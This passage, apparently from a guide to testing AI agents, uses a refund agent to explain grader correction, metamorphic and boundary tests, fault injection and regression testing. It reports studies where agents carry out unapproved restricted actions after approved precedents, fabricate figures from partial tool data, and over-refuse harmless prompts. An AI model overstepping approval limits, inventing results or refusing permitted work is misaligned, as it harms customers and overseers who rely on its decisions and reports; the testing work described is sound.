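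*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from different peer reviewers as similar or not. It measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs, then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. This assumes constant error rates, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### When the correction fails

If the shop's grader flagged only 3% of replies, the formula would give a true failure rate of −2.4%. A grader with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of replies even when none is faulty, so either the sample was unusual or the measured specificity is wrong.

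The formula is also unreliable when a grader does little better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires a grader to flag faulty answers more often than sound ones. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.05, the formula's denominator is 0.05, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the result.

A new model can change the grader's error rates. Suppose the shop replaces the agent's model, and the new one writes more elaborate apologies, which the grader more often mistakes for promises. Specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.92, while the true failure rate stays at 3.5%. The grader now flags 10.9% of replies. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 6.9%, about twice the true rate.

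Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen).

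Fiedler also tried separate error rates for each model. The resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, reflected the uncertainty but was too wide to be useful. Another method starts from each model's own human-labelled answers and refines the estimate with the grader's verdicts. It got the direction right but put the gap at about 15 points. In mathematics, where the two models were nearly level, the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, even though the grader's error rates on the two models did not clearly differ. After a model change, the shop should therefore have people label a fresh sample of the new model's replies.

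### Comparing outputs with one another

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how outputs should relate when a tester changes the input in a known way. For example, a number and its negative have the same square, so a tester can run a squaring function on 1,234.5 and −1,234.5 and check that the results match without knowing what either should be. Swapping the order of two answers to check a grader for position bias works the same way.

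Researchers introduced metamorphic testing for ordinary software in 1998. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, brought similar checks into wide use for language software. Its invariance tests change an input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, replacing one city's name with another in a message to an airline should not change a program's rating of how positive the message is. Its directional tests specify which way the output may change. Adding a complaint to the message, for instance, should not make the rating more positive. CheckList also includes simple cases with known answers.

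In *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, Enişer (2025) also uses relations to test models that translate code between programming languages. One such relation is that renaming a parameter in the original function should not change the number of parameters in the translated function.

For the refund agent, a useful invariance rule is that rewording a request must not change the decision. The tester keeps the database fixed, with a $40 kettle bought ten days ago, and runs the agent on two messages:

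- "My kettle is broken. Can I have my money back?"
- "The kettle I bought from you has stopped working, and I'd like a refund for it."

Code then compares the refund records and transfer logs of the two runs. The relation holds if the agent refunds the same amount in both runs or transfers both requests, however much its replies differ. A directional rule for the same agent is that making the purchase older must never turn a transfer into a refund.

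### How many failures are real

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them, including paraphrasing a text, adding spelling mistakes, swapping words for synonyms and adding an irrelevant sentence. They applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things in a text are related. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. Each test consisted of an original input and one or more changed versions.

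On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, and it ranged from 0% to 80% across relations. All three models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would do. The study's evidence on false alarms is more useful, because the tests themselves caused many of them.

Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. False alarms most often came from the way the program had changed the input. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which changes the question too much to expect the same answer. Other false alarms came from how the program compared outputs, for example when it failed to recognise that two answers both meant "unknown". The hand-checked sample gave rare and common violations equal weight, so multiplying 18% by 62% would not give the overall rate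 of real faults.

The refund test avoids the comparison problem because code compares the payments. Rewording the request can still cause false alarms. If the customer's order also includes a $90 toaster, changing "a refund for the kettle" to "a refund for my order" raises the amount to $130, so the agent should transfer the request.

A single mismatch can also come from sampling. Cho and colleagues repeated the 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times. Only 28% failed every time, and 38% failed in half the runs or fewer. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, but a tester who runs each pair once could spend a lot of time on failures that don't recur. The shop should run each wording several times and compare how often the agent gives a refund for each.

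### Consistent but wrong

A relation compares outputs only with one another, so an agent that makes the same mistake every time can satisfy it. The table shows the rewording rule applied to the $40 kettle.

| Bought | Correct decision | Original wording | Reworded | Rewording rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days ago | Refund | Refund | Refund | Holds |
| 10 days ago | Refund | Refund | Transfer | Broken |
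| 45 days ago | Transfer | Transfer | Refund | Broken |
| 45 days ago | Transfer | Refund | Refund | Holds |

In the last row, the agent pays twice when it should pay nothing, but the test still passes. An agent that ignored the purchase date would pass with any wording.

Cho and colleagues could measure this blind spot because their test data included correct answers. In about 27% of tests, the relation held although the model's answer to the original input was wrong. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed. Checking the relations therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong original answers, although some of those were acceptable answers that differed from the stored one. It also caught faults that checking the original answers against the stored ones could not. In about 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the model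 got the changed version wrong.

The shop can cover part of the gap by adding one case with a known answer. If the agent correctly transfers the 45-day request in its original wording and makes the same decision for 20 rewordings, all 21 decisions are correct. The shop can also require the decision to change from a refund to a transfer when the purchase date moves from ten to 45 days ago. This test would catch an agent that refunds everyone, but not one that applies a 40-day limit instead of the shop's 30-day limit.

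## Boundary tests at the limits of rules and inputs

If an agent applies a 40-day limit instead of the correct 30-day one, only a test on a day from 31 to 40 will catch the error. Day 31 is the best choice because it catches any limit that is too long.

### Equivalence classes and boundary values

Testers of ordinary software divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes, groups that should be handled the same way under the requirements. For the refund amount, one class runs from $0.01 to $100.00 and another starts at $100.01. Zero, negative amounts and text such as "forty" need their own classes. One test case per class is enough if the software handles every input in the class the same way. That assumption is most likely to fail at the edges, where a programmer may have written "less than 100" instead of "at most 100", so boundary value analysis adds cases at the edge and just to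 either side of it. *Understanding on the Edge* (2026) calls this a textbook technique, but notes that it gets harder when inputs are complex and requirements are informal, as they are for a support agent.

The shop has two limits, so three amounts and three days give nine cases.

| | Day 29 | Day 30 | Day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99.99 | Refund | Refund | Transfer |
| $100.00 | Refund | Refund | Transfer |
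| $100.01 | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |

An agent that refunds only amounts below $100 fails two cases in the middle row, and one that ignores the date fails two in the last column. The bottom right case breaks both limits, so an agent that checks only one of them passes it.

The table also requires the shop to define what counts as a day. If a customer buys a kettle at 11 p.m. on 1 March and asks for a refund at 11:30 p.m. on 31 March, the request comes on day 30 by the calendar but more than 30 full 24-hour periods after the purchase.

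*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents on 11 families of conduct rules, and the failures were concentrated in two families that need date arithmetic. One covers a 14-day window for withdrawing from a credit agreement, counted from the day after signing. Agents handled only 67% to 71% of those cases correctly, depending on the harness, and adding a reviewer made no difference. Some of these failures may instead come from an exclusion for mortgages in the same family. The shop could avoid the arithmetic by having its lookup tool return the number of days since purchase. Ordinary code tests could then check the count, and the model would only have to compare 31 with 30.

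The grader needs boundary tests too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a scheduling task in the benchmark WorkArena++ that allows at most one hour between requests. The task's grader used a limit of 24 hours, so it accepted a two-hour gap. In LegalBench, a grader deleted the decimal point from $259,487.13, read the answer as 25,948,713 and rejected it. The same fault would turn the shop's $100.00 into $10,000. A tester can find such errors before running any agent by giving the grader made-up refund records on both sides of each limit.

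### Too many combinations

Suppose the agent's behaviour could depend on ten settings, such as the payment method, the language and the type of product, and each has four possible values. That gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 combinations. Running each once, at one per second, would take about 12 days.

Pairwise testing uses a much smaller set of tests, in which every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so the set has to cover 720 combinations. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair. Covering all 16 combinations of a pair therefore takes at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen are enough to cover all 720.

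The 30 tests can miss faults that appear only when three particular values occur together. For example, the agent might pay the wrong amount only when a customer writes in Spanish, paid by gift card and has already had a partial refund. Ten settings have 7,680 such three-way combinations, and 30 tests can cover at most 3,600 of them. Invalid values can also hide faults. A $400 refund request for a gift-card purchase should end in a transfer, so it counts towards covering gift cards without testing a gift-card refund. Testers therefore usually put invalid values in separate cases.

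### When the limit is inside a model

If the shop's refund tool has code that rejects amounts above $100, the tester can read the limit and test on both sides of it. If the limit is only a sentence in the model's instructions, the tester doesn't know at what amount the agent's behaviour changes. The agent might refuse a $400 refund every time but grant one of $100.01 in some runs, and the customer's wording might affect how often it does so. Its effective limit may then be a range of amounts that it sometimes refunds.

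Earlier events in a session can change whether a model enforces a rule. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave 13 open models queues of ten requests to delete files, remove software packages or pay refunds. Refunds above a set limit required a manager's approval. Each queue had two versions that differed in one early item. One version had an ordinary request there, and the other had a restricted request that someone had properly cleared, such as a large refund with a manager's approval. Both versions later included a restricted request that nobody had cleared.

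Nemotron-3.5-Lightning was the most affected model. It wrongly carried out the later request in 813 of 1,536 runs after the cleared request, compared with 84 after the ordinary request. Violations by Qwen3.5-9B rose from 1 to 45 in 192 runs. Seed-OSS-36B was the least affected, with a rise from 0 to 4 in 1,536 runs that could be chance. Violations became more common as the value of the approved item, such as the refund amount, got closer to that of the forbidden item. When Tian and colleagues wrote each item's status next to it, the effect shrank by at least 87% in every model they tried.

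These were small models with their reasoning switched off, and the task prompt didn't state the rule, so the shop's agent may well do better. The shop can check by running its $100.01 case twice, once in a new conversation and once after a refund that a manager has approved.

Stating a limit in the prompt can also change a model's estimate of the quantity being limited. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), models reviewed code and reported a probability, which they had to compare with a threshold. Mistral's model reported exactly the threshold in 37 of 80 cases when the prompt stated it, and in none of 80 when the prompt left it out. DeepSeek's reports also changed, but hardly more than when the same prompt was repeated. An agent estimating the cost of a damaged item could similarly be drawn to $100 if the prompt states that limit.

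Models can also apply a limit to the wrong total. *LiveMACE* (2026) describes how two trading models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.4, had to keep each holding below 15% of a portfolio. Both treated 15% as a target, and neither properly combined its existing holding, the new order and price changes. If the shop decides that its $100 limit applies to the whole order, it should add cases where a customer who has already received $60 asks for $40.00 or $40.01 more.

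### Searching for the band

A tester can find the middle of the band by repeatedly halving an interval:

1. Choose an amount that the agent almost always pays and one that it almost never pays, such as $100 and $400.
2. Run the amount halfway between them, $250, 40 times and count the payments.
3. If the agent paid in more than half the runs, $250 becomes the new lower amount. Otherwise, it becomes the new upper amount.
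4. Repeat. Six rounds, or 240 runs, narrow the interval from $300 to less than $5.

The result is the amount the agent pays about half the time. The tester can find the edges of the band by repeating the search for the amounts the agent pays 95% and 5% of the time. The band may also start below $100 if the agent transfers some valid requests.

Forty runs give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 7.9 percentage points, so the observed rate will usually fall between 35% and 65%. Near the middle of the band, the search can easily move in the wrong direction, so the last rounds need more runs. The edges are even harder to measure, because an agent that pays 7% of the time has about a 5% chance of paying in none of 40 runs. Low rates matter because customers can ask again. Tian and colleagues point out that at a rate of 5% per request,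 14 independent requests are more likely than not to produce at least one violation.

The method assumes that payments become steadily rarer as the amount rises. The agent might treat $150 differently from $149, so the tester should also try a few amounts outside the final interval. The tester could search over the amount and the date together by fitting a curve that separates passing from failing cases and placing new tests near it. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Aliashrafi Jodat, 2026) does this with logistic regression for software that controls physical equipment.

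Wording has no numeric scale that testers can repeatedly halve to find a boundary. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) explains that mapping exactly where a model's output changes is infeasible because it would require comparing every possible reply with every other. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets as a partial solution. Experts made small edits to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changed, and models did worse on the edited items than on the originals. But people had to write each edit, and the edits were not adapted to the model being tested.

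Newer methods search for each model's own boundary. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, combine a plain request with changes that make it harder, such as a role-play frame or a length limit. They run each result on the model and score it as

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

where p is the observed pass rate. The score is 1 for a prompt that the model passes half the time and 0 for one that it always passes or always fails. The search then favours requests and changes that have scored well. It also adds more changes after easy prompts and fewer after hard ones.

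Wang and colleagues applied it to nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, in four areas including refusal and instruction following. To check the results, they placed prompts and models on a common scale of difficulty and ability, based on 40 runs of every prompt on every model. The search had found harder prompts for stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. It was less accurate for some models. For one small DeepSeek model, the harmful-request prompts had a predicted pass rate of 83%, when it should have been near 50%. In three of the four areas a language model also graded the answers, so the boundary may partly reflect the grader.

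Wang and Lu (2026) apply a similar idea to factual knowledge in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*. Their system generates questions on both sides of the line between what a model can and cannot answer, and they report that the questions are comparable to human-written sets.

### Requests that look alike

Boundary tests on wording are commonly used for rules about harmful content. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains the word "kill" but asks how to stop a computer program. A model that refuses this request is over-refusing, and one that helps with a harmful request is under-refusing. Training that reduces one error can increase the other, so a suite has to measure both. XSTest, a 2023 suite, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From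 Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest with separate labels for refusal and harm, because a reply that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily helped.

XSTest's safe prompts are now too easy for leading models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports August 2026 tests of six commercial models on these prompts and several other suites. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer suite of harmless requests. The table shows three of the six models. The last column gives the share of prompts for which Anthropic's separate classifier stopped Claude Opus 5 before it finished answering.

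| Suite | Claude Haiku 4.5 refused | Gemini 3 Flash refused | Claude Opus 5 refused | Blocked for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (safe prompts) | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 45.2% | 15.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 97.8% | 94.9% | 80.8% | 16.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 98.4% | 82.2% | 59.7% | 34.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash refused almost as many harmful requests as Haiku 4.5 on StrongREJECT, and only a third as many harmless ones on FalseReject. On HarmBench, its refusal rate was 16 points lower than Haiku's, so how well it appears to balance refusing harmful requests against accepting harmless ones depends on which harmful suite is used. Opus 5 appears to let through 40% of HarmBench requests when only the model's own refusals are counted. Adding the requests blocked by the classifier brings the total stopped to 94.3%, so a team that tests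 the model without the classifier would get a very different result.

Jordan also found evidence of a band. Of the harmless prompts that a model had refused once, 1.9% to 15% got both refusals and answers in four further attempts. That range is only a rough guide, because it rises to 22% to 35% under a looser rule for counting disputed replies. Simple text matching was unreliable because GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. Searching for typical refusal phrases at the start of its replies gave a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from two model graders.

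The shop can build its own pairs. A furious customer who threatens to sue over a $100.00 refund on day 30 should get the money, and a polite customer who asks for $100.01 should be transferred. The shop should report the error rate for each kind of case separately.

### Long conversations and many instructions

A model's context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, the harness may drop or summarise the oldest text, which could include the refund rules. The harness's code sets the length at which this happens, so the tester can run one conversation just below that length and one just above it.

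The agent may also stop following a rule that is still in its context window. To test for this, the shop can put 10, 20, 40 and 80 unrelated turns before the request for $100.01 and compare the pass rates. It should do the same with a valid request for $100.00. If the pass rate falls only for the $100.01 request, the agent is failing to apply the limit. If it falls only for the $100.00 request, the agent has started to transfer valid requests as well.

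The number of instructions is a limit of the same kind. If an agent follows each instruction 98% of the time and its lapses are independent, it follows every instruction in 90% of runs with five instructions and 67% of runs with 20. Real lapses may cluster in the same runs, so the tester has to measure how often the agent follows all the instructions together. The search by Wang and colleagues can measure this for instructions about form, because it adds constraints until a model passes about half the time.

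Testers often set their own limit on tool calls. In the fault tests reported in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), trials stopped after 15 calls, and 23% of trials with no fault still reached that limit. Such a trial shows only that the agent didn't finish in 15 calls, so testers should report it separately from a wrong answer.

### Missing, late and malformed data

An agent also depends on what its tools return. To test this, testers insert faults into the tools' responses, but first they have to decide what the agent should do about each one. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects 10% or 30% of tool calls at random and finds lower scores at every task length. *Bench2Robust* (2026) objects that random faults leave the correct response unspecified. It separates cases where retrying can work, cases where the agent has to switch to another route, and cases where no route is left. For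 a valid $40 request, the shop's expected results might be:

| Fault | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| The order lookup times out once | Retry, then refund $40 |
| The order lookup fails every time | Transfer, with no refund |
| The order record has no purchase date | Transfer, with no refund |
| The refund tool pays, then times out | Check the refund records and pay nothing more |

Agents cope better with visible errors than with plausible but wrong data. Kraishan ran six models through 1,920 trials and found that they treated an explicit error, such as a timeout, as a problem in 91.3% of cases, but a wrong value in the right format in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool call had worked, so some apparent detections were probably false alarms. An instruction to check each result made no clear difference in the two models Kraishan tried it on.

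Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, looked at the final answers instead. They inserted nine kinds of fault into tasks with known answers and ran four agents 2,100 times. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. In a controlled comparison at the same point in each task, agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. Telling agents never to invent values reduced these answers overall but didn't help with partial data, probably because the agents hadn't noticed anything was missing.

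*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reports the same pattern in 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used wrong data.

The shop's riskiest case may therefore be a lookup that succeeds but leaves out an earlier refund, because the agent sees no error message and may pay again. A check on the refund records would catch the second payment, but it wouldn't catch an agent that reads a wrong date and tells the customer the wrong refund deadline. In Kraishan's trials, wrong values had little measurable effect on the final state, even though agents failed to flag them 41% of the time. To catch faults in data that the agent only reads, the shop also has to grade the agent's reply.

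## Regression tests after a change

In ordinary software, when a regression test that used to pass now fails, an edit has usually broken something. With an agent, the test may have failed by chance, or the model's provider may have changed something without telling anyone.

### Triggers and baselines

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes after which tests should be rerun: changes to the model, its instructions, settings such as temperature, the surrounding code and the external tools. Zhou adds changes to retrieval, the step in which a system looks up documents to put in the model's prompt, and major updates to the documents themselves. If the shop's agent looks up the refund policy on an internal page and someone rewrites that page, the agent may start deciding differently with the same model and the same instructions. Tests should also be rerun after changes to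 the software and hardware that run the model, because these can alter its output too.

A regression test compares the new version's result on each case with the old version's. Zhou recommends running a frozen suite of core tasks and past failures before and after the change, and grading both runs with the same oracles. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a way to turn a recorded failure into a regression test.

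If the old version still runs, the shop should rerun it alongside the new one, because results stored in March depend on the payment tool as it was in March as well as on the old model. The shop should also keep one earlier release as a fixed reference to catch gradual losses. If each of ten releases loses 0.3 percentage points, no single drop will look alarming, but the total loss is three points.

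### Fixed and broken cases

Suppose the shop replaces the agent's model and runs 500 cases once on each version.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 435 | 15 | 450 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

Suppose a change to an AI system fixes 20 of the 500 tasks in a test suite but breaks 15 others. The pass rate rises from 90% to 91%, but the fixes don't help the 15 customers whose tasks now fail. Each new failure is called a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that go from right to wrong, which here is 15 / 500, or 3%.

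McNemar's test, from 1947, checks whether the fixes outnumber the breaks by more than chance would explain. It uses only the 35 cases on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally good, each of those cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 15:

p = 2 × P(X ≤ 15), where X follows a binomial distribution with 35 tosses and probability 0.5

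This comes to about 0.50, so two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven half the time. With 25 or more differing cases, testers can also use an approximation, given in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026):

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of breaks and fixes. Here χ² is 16 / 35, or 0.46, which gives the same p-value.

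A small suite can give stronger evidence than this. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one. The exact p-value is about 0.04, because eight of the nine changed results are improvements.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided test that checks only for deterioration. They compare results case by case because both versions of the model answer the same questions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Treating the two pass rates as independent would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical comparison, and real losses would be mistaken for noise.

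Even the paired test can miss a loss that matters to the shop. With 35 differing cases, at least 23 would have to be breaks for the one-sided p-value to fall below 5%. The new version could break 22 cases and fix 13, a drop of 1.8 percentage points, and the p-value would still be above 5%. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that two versions are equally good.

The test also gives every case the same weight. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines an agent regression as a statistically significant drop in quality, and by that definition the shop's new model has not regressed. But if one of the 15 broken cases is a $400 payment to a customer who was owed nothing, the shop should investigate before releasing the new model. A sensible policy is to keep a short list of cases that must not break, run each of them several times, and use the paired test for the rest.

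### Comparing an unchanged system with itself

Some of the 15 breaks may have nothing to do with the new model. If an agent passes each of 50 cases 90% of the time, and the suite is run twice with no changes, the chance that a given case passes the first time and fails the second is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Over 50 cases, that averages 4.5 apparent negative flips and 4.5 apparent fixes. The chance of at least one negative flip is about 99%, so a rule that blocks a release after any new failure would block almost every release.

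The pass rate alone isn't enough to predict how many cases will flip between pass and fail from one run to the next. A suite in which 45 cases always pass and five always fail also scores 90%, but it produces no flips. To find out how many to expect, the shop has to run the suite twice on the old version and count the cases whose results change.

Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 25,282 benchmark questions. They repeated the same command at temperature zero, then changed the hardware, then tried compressed versions that store numbers less precisely to save memory and time.

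| What changed | Scores that flipped | Change in accuracy | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same command again) | 1.31% | +0.02 points | No |
| Different graphics processors | 2.73% | +0.14 points | No |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 8.71% | +0.04 points | No |
| 8-bit numbers in the model's working memory only | 9.03% | −0.79 points | Yes |
| Model's weights compressed to 4-bit numbers | 12.63% | −1.73 points | Yes |

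Even rerunning the identical command changed about 330 scores. The two 8-bit versions flipped nearly the same share of scores, but only one was worse, with about 1,240 breaks to 1,040 fixes. In the other, breaks and fixes were almost equal. The number of flips is therefore a poor measure of quality unless the shop separates breaks from fixes. Detecting a loss of 0.79 points also required a very large suite.

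The shop can find out which of its 15 breaks are real by running both versions ten more times on each case. If the old model passes a case ten times and the new one passes it once, the break is almost certainly real. If both pass nine times, the new model's original failure was probably due to chance. The shop should leave the original runs out of this count, because it picked these cases for having passed on the old version and failed on the new one.

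Cases that never flip take compute to run but add no information to a paired test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing them. They ran the unchanged model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never varied. The remaining questions contained 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that the 8-bit working memory caused.

That shortcut is riskier when the shop switches to a different model. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied updates between OpenAI models in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* and found that for 63.8% of the newly wrong answers, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs. A new model can fail at something the old one never got wrong, so the shop should keep its steady cases when it switches.

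### Judging similar cases together

A single case is too noisy to judge a new version by, and the overall pass rate can rise even if the agent gets worse for one group of customers. Testers therefore also judge groups of similar cases, called slices. Suppose the shop sorts its 500 cases into ten slices of 50, and 12 of the 15 breaks fall in the slice for orders with an earlier partial refund, where the new model fixed nothing. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, all 12 changed results in that slice would be breaks about once in 4,096 times. Even with ten slices, the chance of at least one showing such a result is only about 0.2%. The new model almost certainly handles these orders worse, even though the overall pass rate rose.

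The shop has to define its slices before it sees the results, because searching through enough groupings will always turn up one that looks bad by chance. Kübler and colleagues address a related problem with many benchmarks. They simulate how often chance alone would make the worst benchmark look as bad as it did, and the same calculation works for slices.

Ma and colleagues argued for testing slices in 2023, using models that are now long out of date. They had five GPT-3.5 models label online comments as toxic or not, with four different prompts, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across the updates, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% made at least one correct answer wrong. In a set of software discussions, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the newly wrong answers. Ma and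 colleagues proposed that a test fail when a slice's score changes by more than a set threshold.

They also found that the same update could help one prompt and hurt another. One update cut the simplest prompt's accuracy by 9.6 points on one set of comments but raised the accuracy of a prompt with worked examples. A team that tests a new model only with the old model's prompt may reject a model that would do better after a few edits to the prompt.

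Ma and colleagues relied on labels that other researchers had already attached to the discussions, and most suites have no such labels. *CASPER*, from August 2026, forms slices automatically for a coding agent that works on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. It has two stages:

1. It computes ten measures from the logs of the old version, such as the share of turns the agent spent on testing. A search algorithm then groups problems on which the agent behaved similarly and either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed.
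2. After a change, it runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version. A classifier trained on other changes predicts which slices have got worse, and the program ranks them so that developers can look at the likeliest ones first.

Muse and colleagues tried it on two changes of model and two changes of prompt.

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Slices that got worse |
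|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Even the prompt change that raised the success rate by nearly 25 percentage points made a fifth of the slices worse. For all four changes, the ranking placed the worsened slices earlier than a random order did. With four problems per slice, or 208 runs instead of 500 for a suite of 52 slices, it scored 37% to 46% better than the random order. With one problem per slice, the advantage was 8% to 34%. These comparisons used equal numbers of worsened and other slices, so they don't show how well the ranking works when worsened slices are rare.

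The counts of worsened slices are probably too high. Muse and colleagues counted any rise in a slice's failure rate, and they report no comparison of an unchanged version with itself. Their method also groups problems that the old version happened to solve into the same slices, so some decline is likely on any second run. If a slice holds ten problems that the agent solves 95% of the time each, the agent has a 40% chance of failing at least one on a rerun with nothing changed.

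### Unannounced changes in hosted models

Many companies use a model through an API, which sends each request to the provider's servers. They can specify an exact model version in their requests, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may still change the hardware and software behind it, or modify the model to block new attacks. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift under the same model name from the substitution of a different model. It describes a tool that can tell 42 model versions apart with eight questions, but recognising a model doesn't show that its configuration is unchanged since last month.

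Running the whole suite every day would be expensive, and random variation in the results would hide small changes. A more sensitive method uses log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Some APIs return them with each reply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that they can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. They fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares them statistically instead of looking for an exact match.

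Many APIs return only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to the models behind such APIs by using inputs on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. At a temperature of 0.01, an exact tie gives each token a probability of 50%. If a change to the model raises one token's score by 0.02, that token becomes e² times as likely as the other, and its probability rises to 88%. At a temperature of 1, the same change would raise it only to 50.5%. On an input where one token leads by a wide margin, the change would have no visible effect at low temperature.

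Their program finds such inputs by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one first token. It records how often each token appears, then repeats the prompts later and compares the frequencies. They tried this on 131 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and found usable inputs for most of them. They say it costs one thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of similar accuracy that uses only text.

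The method depends on a low temperature, so it would lose much of its sensitivity on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, where users can't set the temperature. It also detects harmless changes, such as a move to new hardware. An alarm is therefore a reason to run the regression suite, which can show whether the refunds are still correct.

When the model's weights are public, the shop can run its own copy and compare the provider's answers with it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses this comparison to catch providers that quietly serve a compressed version. It warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Ordinary customer messages are therefore safer test prompts than random strings.

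### Serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

Providers can also miss changes in their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's responses worse in August and September that year.

On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a much longer context window. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how traffic was spread across servers made it far more common. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On 25 August, a faulty setting on another group of servers began making unlikely tokens probable, so a Thai or Chinese word could appear in the middle of an English answer. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the processors, and the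 software sometimes dropped the most probable token. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug, but engineers had removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

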